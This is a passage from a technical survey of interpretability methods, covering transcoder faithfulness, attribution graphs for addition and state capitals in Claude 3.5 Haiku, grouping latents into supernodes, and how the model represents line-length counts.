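In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) constructs an example of this. Olah calls a replacement model mechanistically faithful if it computes its output in the same way as the original. Just as two sorting algorithms can return the same list by different steps, a transcoder can match a layer's outputs by a different mechanism. Olah describes the note as very preliminary and asks readers to treat it like a few minutes of a colleague's thoughts at a lab meeting, with low confidence in all its claims.

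The original network takes a vector x and returns the absolute value of each entry:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

It has two neurons for each entry, one for positive values and one for negative values, and no neuron combines different entries. In the training data, each entry is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these data recovers the original neurons almost exactly. (Olah uses a penalty based on the tanh function, which levels off for large activations and so comes closer to counting active latents. With an ordinary L1 penalty, the transcoder tends to learn duplicates.)

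Olah then adds one repeated data point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), which makes up a fixed fraction of the training examples. Since the network just computes absolute values, its output on p is p, and it has no special mechanism for this input. But the transcoder learns an extra latent of the form

y += p · ReLU(k p·x − b)

This latent is active on p and writes p. For example, let k = 2 and b = 5. On the repeated point, p·x is 3, so the activation is 2 × 3 − 5 = 1 and the output is exactly right. On other inputs, the latent is active only if the first three entries add up to more than 2.5, which almost never happens. The latents for those three entries are still in the dictionary, but their encoder vectors have rotated so that these latents are inactive on p.

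In effect, this is absorption in a transcoder, because the latent for p fires in place of the latent for "x₁ is positive" and its two neighbours. The new latent is also a composite of the kind Till described, since its decoder vector is the sum of three independent ones.

The new latent forms only if there is both repetition and sparsity. The original solution has three active latents on p, and the new one has one. The saving on each occurrence of p grows with the weight of the sparsity penalty, and the number of occurrences grows with the repeated fraction, so we would expect the total saving to depend on the product of the two, as Olah found when varying them. In exchange, the rotated latents cause some error on other inputs. At a repeated fraction of 5 per cent, the latent formed, but only marginally.

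To detect such latents, Olah compares how far a latent's output on p extends along p with its largest contribution to any one of the first three entries:

m = ReLU(output · p/√3 − largest of the three entries)

The new latent's output is (1, 1, 1) in those entries, so its score is √3 − 1, or about 0.73. An ordinary latent that writes (1, 0, 0) gets 1/√3 − 1, which is negative and counts as zero. The transcoder's total is the sum of its latents' scores. Olah calls this measure crude, and it requires knowing in advance which data point the transcoder may have memorised.

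### How the Jacobian exposes the difference

The network and the transcoder have the same output on the repeated point p, so no test of that output can distinguish them. Later layers receive the same vector from either one, so they compute the same thing. Ablating the new latent in the transcoder would remove the whole output on p, and an attribution method would attribute all of that output to the latent. The network and the transcoder differ in how their outputs would change if the input were slightly different.

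The Jacobian of a layer is the table of these sensitivities. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in output i per unit change in input j. At p, the Jacobians for the first three entries are

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 (transcoder: 2) | 0 (transcoder: 2) | 0 (transcoder: 2) |
| Output 2 | 0 (transcoder: 2) | 1 (transcoder: 2) | 0 (transcoder: 2) |
| Output 3 | 0 (transcoder: 2) | 0 (transcoder: 2) | 1 (transcoder: 2) |

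where the transcoder's values come from the example with k = 2. In the original network, lowering x₁ by 0.1 lowers y₁ by 0.1 and leaves y₂ and y₃ alone. In the transcoder, it lowers all three by 0.2. If we change x₂ from 1 to 0, the new latent switches off completely, and its contributions to y₁ and y₃ vanish although neither should change. The other latents would have to make up the difference.

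Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds a penalty for the difference between the two tables:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two Jacobians, J_MLP and J_TC. In the example it is 27, since three diagonal entries differ by 1 and six other entries differ by 2. Computing the full Jacobian of a large layer on every input would take a lot of computation, but random vectors can be used to estimate the penalty with much less. If a random vector v has independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of ‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖² over v equals the penalty, and each sample requires only the change in the output along one direction.

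With this term in the loss, the latent for p disappeared from the toy transcoder. The latents for the first three entries remained slightly rotated, so they matched the original neurons well but not perfectly.

Olah also gives two reasons for caution about using the method on real models. First, a transcoder could satisfy the new term without becoming more faithful, by learning latents with large weights and very negative biases. These latents would be barely active, so they would add little to an L1 penalty, but they would still have a large effect on the Jacobian. Second, if a layer represents features in superposition, matching its Jacobian exactly may be undesirable. When a feature is spread over ten neurons, activating it also makes the layer slightly sensitive to the other features those neurons help represent, and a good sparse description should leave these small sensitivities out.

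The toy example shows that a transcoder can contain latents that don't reflect any step in the layer's computation, but not how often real transcoders contain them. Real training text has many repeated passages and common combinations, so the example's conditions are not unusual. But language models also memorise repeated text, and where they do, a latent for one passage could accurately describe the layer's computation.

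### The Jacobian test on real transcoders

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared the Jacobians of real transcoders with those of the MLPs they imitate. They first separated out latents whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of a single MLP neuron. In a transcoder with 262,000 latents for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, these latents were a small fraction of the dictionary but accounted for over half of all activity in the later layers.

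They measured agreement as the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians, each flattened into a vector. For the whole transcoder at layer 22, this was about 0.3. The neuron-like latents alone reached the same value, while all the other latents together reached about 0.05. So for small changes to the input, most of the dictionary seems to add almost nothing to the description of how the layer works.

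The other latents also depended heavily on the accidents of training. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random seed and counted the latents that had a close match in the other run:

| Dictionary size | Latents that recur with another seed | Of these, neuron-like |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

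Making the dictionary roughly thirty times larger therefore only slightly more than doubled the number of reproducible latents. For comparison, the MLP has 20,480 neurons if we count positive and negative activations separately. If the extra latents in a large dictionary corresponded to distinctions that the layer makes, we would expect many more of them to appear in independent runs.

Shabalin and Piotrowski say that splitting and absorption do not appear in their transcoders by default. That may be true of the neuron-like latents, most of which come in groups of two or three per neuron, but the transcoders also contain very narrow latents. For about 76 per cent of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers found a latent whose strongest example was that phrase, while almost no neuron was specific to a single phrase. They are unsure whether the model itself represents such narrow features.

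Another result casts doubt on whether predicting a layer's output is the same as capturing what the network uses. The researchers built an alternative replacement for the MLP that kept only the most active neurons and adjusted their combined output with a trained linear map. It reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately than the transcoders did but preserved the model's predictions better. Some of the output that a transcoder is trained to predict must therefore have little effect on later computation. Splitting a feature can reduce the transcoder's loss by describing that part of the output more accurately.

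These results are somewhat less damaging than they may seem. The MLP's Jacobian is a sum of one term per neuron, so a latent that copies a neuron will match one of them. A real feature spread over dozens of neurons would be harder to recognise by this measure, particularly if, as Olah argues, a good description should omit some of the Jacobian. The test also covers only small changes to the input. The paper also includes a case that favours the learned latents. When Gemma translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons with several unrelated meanings are active, and the transcoder combines neurons into latents that are specific to red. The finer latents are easier to interpret here, though the authors regard this as preliminary.

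### When a transcoder leaves out a step

Cross-layer transcoders can depart from the original network in another way, because a latent in an early layer can write directly to the outputs of later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a two-layer network that computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

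e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

For example, if a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. The second layer computes i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ. The answer therefore depends on the intermediate results e to h, and disabling the second layer's neuron removes the answer.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without activating any latents in the second layer. Four of its eight working first-layer latents each responded to one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. The other four handled cases in which one of the pairs was equal. Ordinary transcoders trained separately for each layer on the same data kept the second step.

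The transcoder has thus replaced a two-step computation with narrow latents for particular cases. Someone who inspected them would find four interpretable latents for four kinds of true input, but could not tell from the latents alone that the network checks two pairs separately and then combines the results, without ever distinguishing the four cases as wholes.

The sparsity penalty favours this solution. Once a latent is active in the first layer, writing to another layer adds little to the penalty. A common version of the penalty depends on the length of the latent's concatenated decoder vectors. Two vectors of length one have a joint length of √2, or about 1.41, while the lengths for two separate latents would add up to 2.

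Readers of an early version of the work disagreed about how much this matters. One suggested testing inputs other than 1 and −1, arguing that an unfaithful description is a problem only if it makes wrong predictions on new inputs. The researchers thought the experiment worthwhile but replied that two procedures can agree on every input and still be different, as with different methods of multiplication. Another reader pointed out that a single layer is enough to compute the function, so it was unclear why a single-step description should count as a failure. The reply was that a transcoder is supposed to show how this network solves the problem, and this network uses two steps.

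On splitting, the researchers have the stronger argument, because whether a network uses a distinction is a question about its mechanism. Still, the challenge about new inputs suggests that the most practical way to settle such questions is to test on inputs outside the training data, since differences in mechanism usually show up somewhere among them.

The evidence from real models is weaker. The researchers used both kinds of transcoder to study how Gemma 2 2B continues the MIT software licence, where the next word is "sell". The layer-by-layer transcoders contained broad latents for lists of present-tense verbs. Steering these latents changed the prediction to "selling" and had similar effects in a licence the researchers had invented. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to these latents, and its account looked like pure memorisation. The steering result suggests that the broad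 latents capture something real, but the cross-layer account can't be ruled out because nobody knows the model's true circuit.

Proposed changes to the penalty have not yet solved the problem. One reader penalized each decoder vector separately in transcoders for Qwen 3 and saw little change in how activity was spread across layers. In preliminary measurements on two public cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, which agrees with the toy model.

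### What a transcoder split establishes

If two sibling latents in an accurate transcoder have different decoder vectors, the layer's output probably differs, on average, between the inputs that activate them. An SAE can't show this, because its latents may describe variation that doesn't affect the next layer's output. A swap test in the original model is still needed to show that later parts of the network respond to the difference. Whether the layer itself separates the inputs where the latents do also has to be tested, by changing the layer's input.

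Years are a convenient case for testing the second claim. Goodfire's latent 461858 contributes only for starting years up to 1714. An experimenter could gradually move the MLP's input vector from its value for 1714 to its value for 1715, recording the Jacobians of both the MLP and the transcoder along the way. The transcoder's Jacobian should change abruptly when the latent switches off. If the MLP's Jacobian also changed abruptly there, and by more than it does between 1712 and 1713, that would be some evidence that the network itself uses the boundary. If it changed smoothly throughout, the latent would be one piece of a continuous relationship.

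Olah would count the second outcome mainly as a loss of simplicity, since many discrete latents can approximate a continuous quantity accurately without misrepresenting the mechanism. The distinction is fair, and this criticism is much milder than the one raised by the latent for p. But the second outcome would also mean that the number of year latents was a property of the transcoder, so it would be a mistake to ask how many GPT-2 really has.

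## Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the grouping of features in attribution graphs

The year-comparison studies did not swap one narrow latent for another in the original model. Researchers at Anthropic did so for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that the company released in October 2024. They chose the latents using attribution graphs, which trace how a model arrives at one answer. These graphs usually contain many similar latents, so researchers group them to make a graph readable, which assumes that the differences within a group don't matter.

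### Building a graph for one prompt

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, begin with a cross-layer transcoder that stands in for all of the model's MLPs. The one for Haiku had 30 million latents. By itself, such a replacement is a rough copy. In a smaller 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder led to the same most likely next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The researchers therefore fit the copy to each prompt in three steps:

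1. They run the original model and record its attention patterns and the factors by which it normalises its activations.
2. They hold both fixed at these values in the copy.
3. At each layer and token, they add an error term, which is the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's.

On that prompt, the copy now has exactly the same activations and output as the original. The only nonlinear step left is the threshold that determines whether a latent is active. An earlier latent's contribution to a later one is therefore its activation times a weight, as in the method of Dunefsky and colleagues. Here, the weight covers all the fixed paths between the two latents. These contributions add up to the later latent's whole input before the threshold. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer* that freezing the other nonlinearities makes these values exact,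 whereas earlier methods had to estimate them.

The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the likely next tokens, and its edges are the contributions between them. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes with the most influence on the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth.

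The edges are exact for the copy, but the original model may work differently, as with the transcoders that matched a layer's outputs by another mechanism. The graph also omits effects on where the model attends. The researchers therefore treat a graph as a set of hypotheses and test them by intervening in the original model.

### Two paths to the sum

One of the researchers' prompts was "calc: 36+59=". To find out what each latent did, they recorded its activation at the equals sign for all 10,000 problems from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99. This showed them exactly when the latent was active on this task, so they did not have to guess from examples of text.

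The main latents formed two paths, one for the approximate size of the numbers and one for their last digits:

| Step | Approximate size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the numbers | About 30, about 59 | Ends in 6, ends in 9 |
| Prepare to add | Add something near 57 | Add something ending in 9 |
| Combine the numbers | About 36 plus about 60 | 6 plus 9 |
| Describe the sum | About 92 | Ends in 5 |

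Later latents combine the two results. If the first path narrows the sum to a range of fewer than ten numbers, that range contains at most one number ending in 5. The model can therefore get 95 without carrying a 1 from the units to the tens, which people do when they add on paper.

The latents in the third row act as a lookup table, with separate entries for different pairs of last digits. A sparsity penalty could create such narrow entries by itself, but there is another reason to expect an intermediate step of this kind. Suppose that a unit's input before its threshold is a sum of one amount for each number, f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b) + c. Then

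f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

If the unit is active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3, both terms on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be positive too. The unit will therefore also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, and can't respond only to problems whose answer is 5. A unit can respond to only a single pair of digits, because it can have a threshold that only those two digits together exceed.

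This restriction applies to the model's own neurons as well as to the transcoder's latents. The network therefore needs some step between reading two digits and representing their sum, although that step need not use one unit for each pair. In concurrent work, Kantamneni and Tegmark describe addition in terms of periodic patterns in how models represent numbers. Ameisen and colleagues discuss this work and accept that their own latents may not be the simplest way to divide the computation, and that some less important latents could be artefacts of such patterns.

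### Replacing one pair of digits with another

To test the graph, the researchers suppressed each group of latents in turn by reversing its sign. Suppressing the last-digit latents for either number weakened the whole last-digit path but left most of the size path intact. Suppressing the size latents weakened the size path instead and left most of the last-digit path intact. Suppressing the "6 plus 9" latents spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers, so the model still computed the approximate size of the sum.

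When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latent for a final 6, Haiku confidently answered 98, as if it had added the remaining 9 to itself. Suppressing the latent for a final 9 didn't fit that pattern, because it produced 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. They warn against reading much into such patterns. Like ablations, these experiments also can't isolate the difference between one digit and another.

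A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), contains a cleaner test. The "6 plus 9" latent was also active in many texts that were not written as sums. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Haiku had to predict the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" latents with "9 plus 9" latents, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

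This is a swap test between two narrow latents of the same kind. Both signal that the model should add two last digits, so swapping them preserves that signal. If later layers had used only this shared signal, the model would still have predicted 1995. Instead, the last digit became 8, as the latents' labels implied. Suppressing the "6 plus 9" latent changed the prediction mainly through the latents for the sum and had only a weak direct effect on the output, which matches the pathway in the graph.

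The result is better than grade 2 on the four-grade scale. Lindsey and colleagues describe no random-direction control for this swap, which grade 3 formally requires, but a random disturbance would be unlikely to change only the last digit, and to the predicted value. Grade 4 would also require finding the neurons or attention heads that read the difference, because the latents for the sum belong to the transcoder.

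The citation also makes it less likely that the label depends on the wording of the original prompt, as it seemed to for some of the year latents. The same latent was active in a table of astronomical observations, where one observation began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes, so the next number was 45. If the transcoder had only memorised sums written with a plus sign, there would be no reason to expect one latent to be active in all these places.

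The citation is one published example, however, and Lindsey and colleagues say they chose cases where their method worked. They estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Interventions of this kind also hold the MLP outputs at precomputed values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects within those layers agree with the graph. The change in the model's final answer is more informative because it is not guaranteed.

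### Merging latents into supernodes

Latents can be labeled more precisely for addition than for most other tasks. In most graphs, Ameisen and colleagues find several latents with similar meanings and merge them into a supernode. For example, in a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", the 18-layer model had to complete the acronym "NDAG". Three latents responded to "Digital", each in different cases and contexts. All three had positive edges to the same later latents, and only the word's first letter mattered for this prompt, so the researchers treated the three as one unit.

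The researchers have no fixed rule for merging latents into groups. Depending on the claim they want to test, they group latents that are active in similar contexts, have similar effects on the output, or have similar edges. They generally want the members of a group to activate each other and to have effects of the same sign on later nodes. They tried clustering latents automatically by decoder vector or by connections, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

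A group can contain similar latents for reasons other than splitting. A model may strengthen the same information over successive layers, and a set of single-layer transcoders will then have a latent for it at each layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from such transcoders had a chain of seven nodes, all of them Copenhagen latents. Merging these may hide the repetition, but it doesn't remove a distinction between kinds of input.

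Other cases look much more like splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with the word "during", but found no latent that was active on all twelve. The latents also seemed to become less general as the transcoder grew. The researchers describe these latents as at the wrong level of abstraction. Each may represent a real kind of context in which a person would say "during", but an investigator often wants the general category.

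They acknowledge that merging by hand probably loses information and makes it hard to study a mechanism across prompts, because different members of a group are active each time. In the longer run, they hope for dictionaries that contain both broad and narrow latents, possibly using Matryoshka SAEs, and they suggest that the right level depends on what the investigator wants to study. That is sensible advice for reading a graph, but the addition swap shows that some merges are too coarse. An investigator who merged "6 plus 9" with "9 plus 9" could not explain why the model predicts 1995 and not 1998.

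Another of their experiments gives some reason to doubt that finer latents always bring the copy closer to the original. They made the same small change in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the agreement fell over further layers. Larger transcoders did not improve the agreement, and the largest ones did slightly worse, even though they reconstructed the MLP outputs better. These results are averaged over many latents, so some of the finer distinctions may still be accurate.

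### Testing a whole group

Researchers usually test a supernode by changing all its members together. On the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Lindsey and colleagues found groups for Dallas, for Texas, for capitals and for the answer, Austin. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but had little effect on the group that promotes capitals, and the model then named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas group with California latents from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

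The researchers had settled the labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they could not have adjusted the groups to fit the results. The swap is good evidence that Haiku uses the state as an intermediate step and distinguishes Texas from California. It provides no evidence about whether the differences between the Texas latents matter, because it changed all of those latents at once.

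The same limitation applies when software forms the groups. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran each latent in a graph on several prompts with related content and grouped the latents by where they were most active. For the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, their method put 458 latents into eight groups. A version of the same graph made by hand had 21 latents in five groups.

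They then tested whether these groups could redirect the model from another state's capital to Austin. Their groups for Dallas, Texas and Austin did so for 40 of the 49 other states, compared with 38 for the human groups. Random sets with the same number of latents in each layer never succeeded. Across all pairs of states, swaps using the automatic groups succeeded 72.8 per cent of the time, against 0.7 per cent for random sets. These figures count the best result from several combinations of groups and strengths, but the random sets had the same advantage.

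The controls are good evidence that the groups contain relevant latents. But two groupings of very different size gave almost the same result, so success in redirecting the answer is weak evidence about where a group's boundary should lie, and even weaker evidence about whether its members are interchangeable. Removing an answer is much easier than replacing it with a particular one, and in three of the four subject areas tested, the random sets were better than the groups at suppressing the original answer.

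### Groups made by a language model

Merging latents by hand can take one to two hours per graph. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave the task to GPT-5 mini, which cost about 5 to 60 cents per graph. GPT-5 mini first describes each latent from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes. It then groups the 50 most influential latents, assigns the rest in batches, and finally merges or drops groups that don't help explain the answer.

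They tested the method on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half about US states and half about countries. In 97 cases, the method produced a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas. In two others, the graph contained the relevant latents but GPT-5 mini left them out, and in the last, the graph contained none. Setting these groups to zero lowered the probability of the right capital, and doubling their activations raised it. The method therefore finds the intermediate step reliably on this task. Like the other tests of whole groups, though, this one doesn't examine the differences between latents within a group.

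Patel and colleagues also compared the groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs, using two scores. For the first, a language model gets a description of a group and has to pick the one latent out of ten that belongs to it. For the second, it has to pick the five texts out of ten that activate the group's members.

| Grouping | Latents per group | Picking the latent | Picking the texts |
|---|---|---|---|
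| Human | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, 50 most influential latents | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, whole graph | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | – | 10% | 50% |

These scores show that the groups have coherent meanings, but not that merging latents loses no causal information, because the wrong options come from latents that belong to no group. If GPT-5 mini merged "6 plus 9" with "9 plus 9" and described the result as "adding last digits", a judge could still easily tell its members from ungrouped latents for punctuation. The scores could even rise when groups become too broad, because a method that puts nearly every relevant latent into some group leaves mostly irrelevant ones as wrong options. This may partly explain why the largest groups in the table score best.

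Descriptions based on text can also hide the differences that matter. Ameisen and colleagues mistook a "6 plus 9" latent for one that represents a sum ending in 5, because of the numbers that followed it in the text, until they checked all 10,000 sums. A language model that grouped latents by such descriptions would merge a step of the calculation with its result. Patel and colleagues found that their method's labels were too coarse to capture the known structure of arithmetic. They note that the method also ignores each latent's layer and position, and the graph's edges.

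### Swaps within a group

In a merged graph, a group's contribution to any later latent is the sum of its members' contributions. This sum is correct on the original prompt no matter how badly the members were chosen, so merging features is a substantive claim only when they could vary separately.

Suppose that two latents in a Texas group both have an activation of 1 and contribute to the latents for two possible answers:

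| | Contribution to "Austin" | Contribution to "Houston" |
|---|---|---|
| First Texas latent | 2 | 1 |
| Second Texas latent | 1 | 2 |
| Both together | 3 | 3 |
| First replaced by more of the second | 2 | 4 |

All the contributions are positive, so the group meets the usual criterion. Suppressing the whole group lowers both answers by 3, as it would if the two latents were identical. Only replacing one latent with the other shows that the first raises Austin more and the second raises Houston more. Within the graph, the replacement is harmless at every strength only if the two latents' weights to all later nodes are in the same proportion. Investigators could check this from the graph before any experiment, but would still have to test the replacement in the original model, where attention can change too.

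Swaps between latents active on different prompts are more useful for studying splitting. An experimenter could take one of the twelve "during" prompts, remove the "during" latent active there and insert one from another prompt at its normal strength. If the model still predicted "during" with about the same probability and continued the sentence in the same way, the difference between the latents would not matter for that prompt. If it predicted "during" but then continued differently, merging the latents would be safe for predicting the next word but not the rest of the sentence.

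In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the latents for sums ending in 5 receive input from both the "6 plus 9" latent and the "7 plus 8" latent. When the model computes 36 + 59, replacing "6 plus 9" with "7 plus 8" should leave the answer at 95, while replacing it with "9 plus 9" should change the last digit to 8. If both predictions held, later layers would be using the last digit of the sum but not which pair of digits produced it.

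Even then, merging "6 plus 9" and "7 plus 8" into a single latent for sums ending in 5 would be misleading. The two latents would have the same effect on the answer, but different digits activate them, and a single unit can't recognise all the pairs whose sum ends in 5 without also responding to some whose sum doesn't. As with the year latents, swapping latents tests only what happens after a latent is active, so experimenters would also have to vary the digits in the prompt and see which parts of the original model respond.

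## Line breaking, where features divide up a continuous quantity

A last digit has only ten possible values, so latents for digits have natural boundaries. The number of characters in a line grows gradually, so a dictionary that divides it into ranges could place the cuts almost anywhere. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku uses this number to decide when to start a new line. They traced the number from the attention heads that compute it to the final decision, so we can compare the latents' ranges with what the network does at each step.

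### The task and the ten latents

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width. To predict where such a line ends, a model has to estimate how many characters the line already contains, compare this with the width of earlier lines, and judge whether the next word fits. The model's input is a sequence of tokens and doesn't include any of these lengths.

The main example has lines of at most 50 characters and stops at "element with atomic number 13, also called". That last line has 42 characters, which leaves room for 8. The next word, "aluminum", needs 10 with its space and full stop, so it has to go on a new line, and Haiku correctly predicts a line break. If the text describes tin instead, the word fits and no break is needed.

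To test line breaking systematically, the researchers removed the line breaks from a varied collection of prose and inserted new ones at word boundaries, with maximum line widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5. At every width, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line.

Their dictionary was a crosscoder with 10 million latents. A crosscoder resembles an SAE, but a single latent can describe activity in several layers. In the attribution graph for the aluminum prompt, two latents on the word "called" seemed to track the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and the other from about 45 to 65. The researchers averaged every latent's activation at each character count and found ten latents whose activity rose and fell smoothly as the line grew. Their ranges widen at higher counts and overlap, so two or three latents are active at a time.

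### The curve that the latents approximate

A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicted the count almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the layer 2 activations separately for each count from 1 to 150 and calculated the principal components of the 150 averages, which are the perpendicular directions along which the averages vary most. It took six components to capture 95 per cent of the variance. In this six-dimensional space, the averages form a twisting curve rather than the straight line that the probe's accuracy might suggest. The curve is a feature manifold of the kind that the third account of splitting predicts.

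When the researchers reconstructed the activations from the ten latents alone, they got nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the latents' decoder directions. The latents therefore mark ten points along the curve, and the relative strengths of the two or three active latents determine a position between those points. This lets ten latents distinguish far more than ten counts.

The curve has a practical advantage over a straight line. If 150 counts lay on a line, either the vectors for high counts would be very long or neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would solve this but use 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps the vectors at similar lengths and neighbouring counts reasonably distinct. But classifiers the researchers trained to read the count had a typical error of 5 characters, so Haiku's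 representation is too noisy to separate 42 characters from 43 reliably. This limits how fine a division of the curve the network could use.

The bending also makes similarity between latents hard to interpret. Neighbouring latents have similar decoder directions, more distant ones have negative cosine similarities, and still more distant ones have positive similarities again. Two count latents can therefore point in somewhat similar directions even though they cover very different parts of the line. The researchers reproduced this pattern in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, in which each point attracted its near neighbours and repelled all the others.

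### How Haiku computes the count

In the January 2026 archival version, Gurnee and colleagues report that attention affects the representation of the count four times as much as the MLPs do. Five important heads in layer 0 each write along a nearly straight line, but the sum of their outputs is curved. These five heads alone predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

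A head roughly estimates the character count from the number of tokens since the last line break, because a token averages about four characters. One head attends to the line break for about the first four tokens of a line and writes a value that stands for about 16 characters. Later in the line, it spreads its attention over recent tokens, writes a higher value, and corrects for whether those tokens are longer or shorter than average. Other heads make the same switch at different points in the line. Haiku therefore builds the count from the contributions of different heads, but nothing in the study suggests that these contributions coincide with the ranges of the ten latents.

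If this account is right, inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt should disturb the count, because some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to this string, which marks positions in files that record changes to code. Inserting it did disrupt the prediction of a line break. The researchers then inserted 180 different pairs of characters. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79, but a few, mostly related to code, lowered it a lot. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to have larger effects.

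### Substituting one count for another

The researchers tested the six-dimensional subspace in two ways. First, they set the activations' components in it to zero at one early layer. This greatly increased the model's loss when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. They used random subspaces with the same number of dimensions as a baseline.

Second, they changed the count at the end of the aluminum prompt from 42 to other values. If a is the activation vector and μ_c is the average activation for count c, the new vector is

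a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They made this change in three consecutive early layers. To keep the text consistent, they changed the count at the previous word, "also", so that it stayed 6 characters behind. Changing only the part of the vector in the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line.

This test swaps one position on the curve for another. Because the network normally produces the inserted value, the activation is likely to stay on the curve. Swapping one latent for another would be harder to interpret. At 50 characters, both latents on "called" may be active, and replacing the first with a latent for 100 characters would leave the second in place. That combination might not occur at any count.

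### Comparing the count with the line width

To compute how much room is left, Haiku needs the width of the earlier lines as well as the current count. It represents the width at the line-break tokens, again along a curve, and certain attention heads compare this width with the count. Gurnee and colleagues call these boundary heads.

A boundary head forms a query from the current token and a key from the earlier line break. Before the head's matrices transform them, the directions for a count and a width are most similar when the two numbers are equal, but the cosine similarity is only about 0.25. Afterward, the similarity reaches almost 1, and the direction for each count aligns with the direction for a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the line break when the current line is nearly full. Gurnee and colleagues found almost no such structure in a random head from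 the same layer.

A simplified example shows why a curve makes this comparison easy. Suppose that the count i lies on a circle at an angle of 2i degrees and the width k on the same circle at 2k degrees. A head that rotates the count by a further 10 degrees gives the score

cos(2(k − i − 5)°)

which is highest when 5 characters remain, whatever the width. If the count and the width were single numbers on a line, the head's matrices could only rescale them. The score would then be proportional to their product, which keeps rising with the count and has no peak near the end of the line.

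One such head is not enough to distinguish all the counts, because it can give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Haiku has several, with different offsets. In one layer, the first head's output varies most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, the second's when 10 to 20 remain, and the third's when 5 to 15 remain. The sum of their outputs traces a curve on which all these counts are well separated, and two dimensions capture 92 per cent of its variance. The researchers repeated both causal tests in this two-dimensional space. Removing it again mainly made the model worse at predicting line breaks, and substituting a different number of remaining characters changed the prediction for the aluminum prompt.

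These results come close to grade 4 for differences in position along the curve, since changing the count changes the behaviour as expected, and the weights show which heads read the count. They don't support the same conclusion about the borders between latents. A latent that is active from 35 to 55 characters covers the same range whatever the column width. But the head in the example above responds most strongly at 45 characters when the width is 50 and at 95 when the width is 100, so no fixed division of the count into ranges matches its response.

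We can also describe the head's score in terms of latents. If f_a(i) is the strength of count latent a at count i, g_b(k) is the strength of width latent b, and w_ab is the weight that the head's matrices give this pair, the score is approximately

Σₐ Σ_b f_a(i) g_b(k) w_ab

As the line gets longer, one count latent's activation falls while the next one's rises, so the score changes gradually. A dictionary with twenty count latents would have different weights but give the same score, as long as it reconstructed the same curve. The network uses the position on the curve, and the number of latents and the borders between them come from how the dictionary approximates that curve.

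As with the year latents, a stricter test would look for an abrupt change at the edge of a latent's range. The researchers substituted a series of counts but did not make this comparison. Results for other quantities suggest the change would be gradual. When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations in Llama-3.1-8B step by step between the averages for neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, the next-token probabilities changed smoothly. They report similar results when the model described a temperature in words or named a colour from its numerical code.

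### The decision to break the line

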